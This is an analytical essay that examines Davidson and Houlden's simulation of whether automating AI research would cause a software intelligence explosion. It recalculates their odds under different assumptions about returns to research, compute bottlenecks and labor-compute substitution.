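Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four to write code, three to decide what to test and interpret the results, and three to wait for experiments. If AI makes coding instantaneous, the project takes six weeks, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. If people then spend two more weeks checking the AI's code, the project takes eight weeks and research is only 1.25 times as fast. ASARA would also take over checking the code, deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If it did all of this instantly, only the three weeks of waiting would remain, and research would be 3.3 times as fast, or faster if the AIs could also shorten the wait.

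The speedup from the first stage of automation is almost no guide to the speedup from the last. A lab could automate most of its coding, see little acceleration, and still speed up sharply once people no longer had to guide each change. Or it could automate everything and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments to run. Coding is also the easiest part to automate. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect choosing experiments to be harder, because good training examples are scarcer and it is harder to tell whether a choice was right.

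The lack of acceleration in 2026 may leave slightly more easy improvements for ASARA to find. Davidson and Houlden's warning about easy improvements applies only if earlier systems have already found them, and a lab that AI has barely sped up has not found many more than it would have without AI.

Evidence on what delays research would be more informative than AI's share of the code. If experiments that are ready to run wait longer for chips as AI writes more of the code, compute is becoming the limit, and ASARA would run into it too. If the work is instead waiting for people to review it, as Google's figure of 88% weakly suggests, ASARA would remove that limit.

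## The odds of a fizzle or an explosion under each assumption

Davidson and Houlden estimate the odds of an explosion using a simulation with four inputs, one of which is the speed-up from deploying ASARA. They run it many times, varying each input widely, and count how often progress becomes very fast. They never vary the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute.

### Four inputs and one rule

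| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λα, the gain in pace from more parallel labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

For the speed-up, r and λα, equal ratios are equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8. For the distance to the limits, every value in the range is equally likely. Each run then follows three steps:

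1. The first doubling of software takes three months, the recent doubling time, divided by the initial speed-up.
2. Each later doubling takes 2^(λα × (1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.
3. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches its limits.

Compute does not appear in these steps. It affects a run only through the values that Davidson and Houlden chose for the speed-up, r, and λα. They draw r and λα independently, although both contain labor's weight α, because, they say, the best evidence is about r itself. They think a more sophisticated method would hardly change the results.

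### How far software could improve

Software progress on fixed chips must eventually stop, since no software could make a pocket calculator think like a top expert. Davidson and Houlden call this limit the effective limits of software. They estimate how far away it is in orders of magnitude of training efficiency, using human learning as a halfway mark.

They take 10^24 arithmetic operations as the computing equivalent of a human lifetime of learning and assume that ASARA takes 10^28 to train. That leaves four orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning, or two to six with uncertainty. They then list ways to improve on human learning:

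| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training data for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on the brain's design | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation in ability | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
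| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest estimated gain comes from comparing the brain with a language model. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 data points in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. Language models do best with about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, so by that standard the brain has far too little data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a different rule.

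Multiplied together, the gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They then add the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between ASARA and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16. Effective training compute, which combines chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of progress.

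Forethought calls the distance between current software and its physical limits a massive remaining uncertainty. The largest historical gain it cites is a hundredfold improvement in the efficiency of training GPT-2 over three years, far less than even the low end of its range. A shortage of compute could also bring the limits closer. If many of the remaining improvements require massive experiments that the lab can't run, returns to software research (r) could collapse long before software reaches its physical limits. The assumption that r declines steadily would then be too optimistic. But r could also stay high until the last order of magnitude of improvement, which would make the assumption too pessimistic.

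### The median run

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The exponent in the second step is −0.05, so the next doubling takes 97% as long as the first.

The outcome depends on how many doublings there are in 11 years of progress. At the recent software pace of four doublings a year, there would be 44. Progress would speed up for only about seven of them, and software would double about 26 times in the first year.

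However, 44 doublings is almost certainly too few to match the published odds. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, and ten years equals 80. If the distance were in years of software progress, at four doublings a year, even the longest they allow, 16 years, would be only 64 doublings. Yet 18% of their runs make ten years of overall progress in one year. The results make sense only if the distance is also in years of overall progress, which puts the median limit at 88 doublings.

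| Doubling | Length if the limit is 44 away | Months since deployment | Length if the limit is 88 away | Months since deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 days | 0.4 | 11 days | 0.4 |
| 9th | 10 days | 3.1 | 9 days | 3.0 |
| 15th | 11 days | 5.1 | 9 days | 4.7 |
| 25th | 29 days | 10.9 | 10 days | 7.7 |
| 35th | 19 months | 68 | 16 days | 11.7 |

With 88 doublings available, progress speeds up for about 15 doublings, until it is a third faster than at the start. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year, which equals about 4.4 years of recent overall progress. With 44 doublings available, the first year brings a little over three years of progress. Neither run looks like runaway growth. Most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up, and r mainly determines how long that speed lasts.

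### What the simulation found

Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that progress at first accelerates. This is the share of their range for r that lies above 1. Their other results concern how much progress fits into a short period:

| Version | 3 years of progress within 1 year | 10 years within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
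| With retraining | 57% | 19% | 41% | 14% |
| With a gradual approach to ASARA | 59% | 32% | 48% | 24% |

They say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. They conclude more broadly that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as now and could be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm change. By their rough calculation, the simulation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in AI 2027.

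Roughly three years of progress separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. An explosion would begin with AI that already matches human researchers. Davidson and Houlden, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million far more capable AIs thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

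Acceleration and fast progress are different outcomes. If the initial speed-up is 32 and r is 0.8, every doubling takes longer than the last, so this is a fizzle. Yet if the limit is 88 doublings away, software still makes three years of overall progress in under seven months. If the initial speed-up is 2 and r is 1.2, progress accelerates, but even the fastest year brings only about 1.3 years of progress.

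#### Retraining

In the retraining version, the lab uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs. Each time progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If it would otherwise take five doublings to make progress twice as fast, it now takes six.

The correction hardly affects the odds because it is tiny when progress accelerates slowly. At r = 1.2, it changes the exponent from −0.05 to about −0.048. The correction also makes progress slow more gradually later, because the lab can let training runs get longer again.

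The correction may be too weak for the fastest runs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can head toward infinity in a finite time only if the time each trip around the feedback loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If that time has a minimum, progress may still be very fast, but it can't keep accelerating in this way. With r at 2.8 and the other inputs at their medians, software eventually doubles in under two hours under the rule in the main simulation. It is hard to see how a lab could test and deploy an improvement that quickly with a fixed number of chips. The estimated chance of ten years of progress in one year depends on runs like these, so it is less trustworthy than the estimated chance of three years of progress in one year.

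#### A gradual approach

In the gradual version, compute doubles 12 times over five years and then stops growing. Because this version starts before ASARA exists, Davidson and Houlden use higher medians, 1.7 for r and 14 years for the distance to the limits. They think these higher medians probably explain why the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. The rise therefore doesn't show that a gradual approach itself makes an explosion more dramatic.

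### Why Forethought's forecasts differ

Forethought published three forecasts within six months. Each concerns a different event, and all assume a fixed stock of chips.

| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | Software progress accelerates after ASARA | 30 to 60% |
| Forethought, April 2025 | Effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year | 10 to 40% |
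| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Software progress at first accelerates | about 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Three years of progress in one year | 57% |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Ten years of progress in one year | 18% |

Eth and Davidson gave the March forecast only in a footnote because they didn't want readers to anchor on it. It assumes that human choices, such as regulation or a deliberate pause, do not prevent the explosion. The forecast range is consistent with their estimate of r, which is 0.5 to 2 after they reduce it to account for fixed compute. If r is distributed log-uniformly over that range, it has a 50% chance of being above 1. The forecast sets no minimum size for the explosion, so an acceleration that soon ended would count.

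Davidson's April forecast used a much higher threshold, a 100,000-fold increase, which is five orders of magnitude or about five years of recent progress. In the August results, the chance of that much progress in one year must be between 18% and 57%. A rough interpolation puts it at 40 to 45%, at or just above the top of the April range. The difference makes sense because the April forecast allows for a hard compute bottleneck, which the August simulation excludes.

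The outlook without a hard compute bottleneck also became less optimistic. In April, Davidson wrote that, without one, the returns to research looked "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Four months later, the median r was only 1.2, and the chance of acceleration without a hard bottleneck was about 60%.

### How the odds depend on r

Since Davidson and Houlden spread r evenly over a threefold range on either side of the median, the chance that progress at first accelerates follows directly from the median:

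chance = 1/2 + ln(median r) ÷ ln 9

The next table applies this formula to four medians, three of which come from different ways of handling fixed compute. The last column gives the progress made in the first year of a run with that r, a speed-up of 8, λα at 0.3 and the limit 88 doublings away. The figures are new calculations, except for the median and the chance of acceleration in the 1.2 row.

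| Median r | How fixed compute is treated | Chance of initial acceleration | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | No cut for compute | 97% | 10.6 years |
| 1.2 | The August paper's cuts | 58% | 4.4 years |
| 0.93 | Larger cut, if compute grew twice as fast as labor | 47% | 2.7 years |
| 0.6 | August cuts, plus a separate halving for constant training compute | 27% | 1.5 years |

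The treatment of fixed compute can thus change the chance of acceleration from near certainty to about one in four. First-year results vary less across the three lower medians because the initial speed-up is the same. At a median of 0.93, slightly more than half of the runs would fizzle from the start, but a typical run would still make almost three years of progress in the first year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some analyses underestimate how fast software has improved, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. Some also ignore innovations that work only at large scale, and correcting that makes an explosion look less likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear. The August estimate has already been lowered to account for the second problem.

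### How the odds depend on ρ

Every run sets ρ to 0, so the spread of results does not reflect uncertainty about ρ. A wide range for r partly makes up for this, since a negative ρ lowers r when ASARA arrives. But a negative ρ also makes r keep falling as labor multiplies, which a lower starting value of r doesn't capture.

The following calculations illustrate the difference, using the median inputs and letting labor's share of research input shrink as the CES formula requires. They give labor and compute equal weights at today's workforce, put the limit 88 doublings away and assume that experiments keep needing as much compute as they do now. The initial speed-up also depends on ρ, and the discount for parallel work applies to all research input.

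| ρ | Initial speed-up | r at deployment | Chance of initial acceleration | Software doublings in the first year | Years of recent overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 58% | 35 | 4.3 |
| −0.1 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 40% | 14 | 1.7 |
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 0.49 | 18% | 9 | 1.2 |
| −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.15 | 0% | 6 | 0.8 |

At −0.4, the value from US factories, even the highest r in the range starts below 1, so every run fizzles. Over the first year, software still improves about 60% faster than its recent pace, but overall progress is less than in a normal year because compute has stopped growing. At −0.2, a typical run makes slightly more than a normal year of progress in its first year.

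These results are less favorable than Davidson's view that values between −0.2 and 0 barely differ early on. He bases this on the pace of research at a given level of labor, but in a feedback loop a slower pace also slows the growth of labor, so the difference compounds. After one year, the typical run at ρ = 0 has nearly four times as many doublings as the typical run at ρ = −0.2.

If every value of ρ from −0.2 to 0 is equally likely, the chance of initial acceleration averages about 40%. That is 18 percentage points below the August result, and the difference comes entirely from treating ρ as uncertain.

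If labor and compute have equal weight at the time ASARA arrives, rather than today, r starts at 1.2 for every ρ and the chance of initial acceleration remains 58%. But if ρ is −0.2 or lower, the acceleration at the median r would end within three doublings.

### What growing compute would change

Real labs would probably keep adding chips, so Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is more likely than their fixed-compute analysis implies. Davidson and Houlden likewise call fixed compute an obviously conservative assumption.

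One simple objection is that steady chip growth makes progress faster but doesn't change whether it explodes. Effective compute is software multiplied by chips, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, and an explosion requires that sum to keep rising. Chips that grow by the same percentage every year add only a constant to the sum. Any sustained acceleration therefore has to come from software, and software that accelerates on its own would do so without the extra chips.

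Chips also help researchers improve software, which the objection leaves out. Let g be the number of software doublings a year and c the number of chip doublings. If extra chips run both more AI researchers and more experiments, the August equations imply that the pace of software progress rises whenever

(λα − β) × g + λ × c

is positive. When r is above 1, the first term is positive and progress accelerates with or without new chips. When r is below 1, the first term is negative, and software progress settles at a steady pace of λc ÷ (β − λα) doublings a year. The objection is therefore right about the long run, as the threshold for sustained acceleration is still r = 1.

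In the short run, progress can accelerate even if r is below 1. Suppose a lab's chips grow fourfold a year, as training compute for the most powerful systems has, so that c is 2. The steady pace is then 6 doublings a year at r = 0.6, only somewhat above the recent 4. At r = 0.93 it is about 53, well above the 32 that follow from a speed-up of 8, so progress would accelerate for some time.

At the median speed-up, progress would at first accelerate for any r above about 0.89, so the chance of initial acceleration would rise from 58% to about 64%. The extra chips would also add at least half a year of progress each year, because extra chips supplied half of recent progress. Eth and Davidson are therefore right if an explosion means acceleration that lasts for some time, or several years of progress in one year, but not if it means acceleration that software can sustain by itself.

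#### When ρ is negative

The objection still holds when ρ is below zero. Once labor is abundant, research input grows only as fast as experiment compute, so the pace of software progress settles at λc ÷ β. With the August medians and chips growing fourfold a year, that pace is 4.8 doublings a year, close to the recent one. If chips were fixed, progress would keep slowing.

Extra chips don't stop labor's share from shrinking. They increase the number of AI researchers and the compute for experiments by the same proportion, but each software improvement adds more researchers. Labor therefore still outgrows compute, unless the improvement also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

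Compute could restore acceleration only if its growth rate kept rising. That would require AI to speed up chip design or factory construction.

### Forecasts since 2025

Davidson and Houlden had not changed their numbers on Forethought's website by October 2026, although they now write r as r_cog there. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, give no probability in their September 2026 paper. They write that the existing evidence is consistent with a "coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion. In their view, productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to trigger one, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

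Their definition is stricter than the March one because, in addition to self-sustaining acceleration, it requires progress that would normally take years to happen in months or less. The median August run, with 4.4 years of progress in one year, would arguably meet this standard, but the typical run at ρ = −0.2 would not.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a newer estimate of 49%, the share of its simulation draws in which an explosion occurs. It defines an explosion as acceleration that continues indefinitely with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. This requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to be above 1. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research increases the labor that the same chips can supply, and capability returns measure how quickly AI removes the limit set by tasks only people can do. The central estimates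 are 1.07 for efficiency returns and 3.45 for capability returns (95% range 0.60 to 8.22).

Efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

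The 49% estimate does not account for scarce experiments. If experiments had half the weight in research, as in the August medians, and the compute needed per experiment did not fall, efficiency returns would be about half as high. If we treat the published range as lognormal, the chance that returns exceed 1 would then fall from about 56% to about 8%. This rough calculation suggests that the near-even odds depend on either labor being the only research input or algorithms greatly reducing the compute that experiments need.
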